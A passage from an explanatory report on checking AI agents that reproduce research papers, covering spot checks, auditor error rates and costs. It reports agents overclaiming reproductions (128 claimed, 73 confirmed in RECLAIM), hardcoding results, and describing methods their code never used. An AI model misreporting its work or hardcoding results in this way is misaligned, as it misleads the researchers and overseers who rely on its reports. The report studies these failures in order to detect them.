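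Agents can disagree because they tested different things. In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, agents matched all 158 targets they had set across 12 runs on four papers, but repeated runs split the same paper into different targets. Fixing the target beforehand, as in RECLAIM, makes the verdicts comparable.

Human spot checks are most useful where agents disagree or claim to have refuted a paper. The challenge's organisers re-verified every claimed refutation and found that some were wrong. Others correctly identified errors, including a flawed theorem and a program whose training objective differed from the one in the paper. Several of the original authors confirmed the problems and began corrections.

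People can also estimate an auditor's false-alarm rate by checking a sample of the discrepancies it reports. Eleven researchers examined 120 of the discrepancies that Iversen and colleagues' auditor had reported and judged 1.7% of them incorrect. Another 8.3% were correct but trivial. This check doesn't measure how many discrepancies the auditor missed. To estimate that, people would have to examine papers that it had passed.

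Expert time is expensive, and repeating the full experiments can cost far more. Falck and colleagues paid £150 for each expert ranking of a small group of replications, so their 117 rankings cost over £17,000. SAI's median cost for a complete reproduction was about $8,900, and 17 papers would have cost more than $100,000 each.

An agent's own report of success is no substitute for re-running its work. In RECLAIM, agents claimed 128 reproductions and the auditor confirmed 73. DeepSeek-V4-Flash erred in the other direction, claiming 19 successes when it had 27. On CORE-Bench, five agents were right 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence identified wrong answers no better than chance.

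### Most of these results came from people

Nearly all the reproduction rates above are for research by people. Evidence about agents' own results comes mainly from checks of their papers and files. For example, EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports that only three of the nine agents in Into the Unknown produced any submission that passed the integrity review. Such a review can find defects, but it does not show whether a result would hold in a new experiment.

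Meng and colleagues independently re-ran agents' code for 75 papers, and FabScore does the same for claims it can't settle by reading. None of the studies described here systematically rebuilt experiments from the agents' papers.

Reproduction rates for papers by humans may not apply to papers by agents. If agents are more likely to hardcode results, as in the BiCA paper, re-running the code is a weaker test of their papers because it reproduces the hardcoded values. An independent rebuild of the BiCA experiment would have to measure the success rate.

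Rebuilding an agent's experiment is also difficult because agents often describe a method that their code doesn't use. A rebuild that follows the paper's description would then test a method the agent never ran. If the results differed, the original measurement might still be correct for the code that ran, but the paper's claim about the method would have no support. Human researchers rarely save every command and failed attempt, but an agent's harness can, so a mismatch should be easier to explain when the developers release those records.
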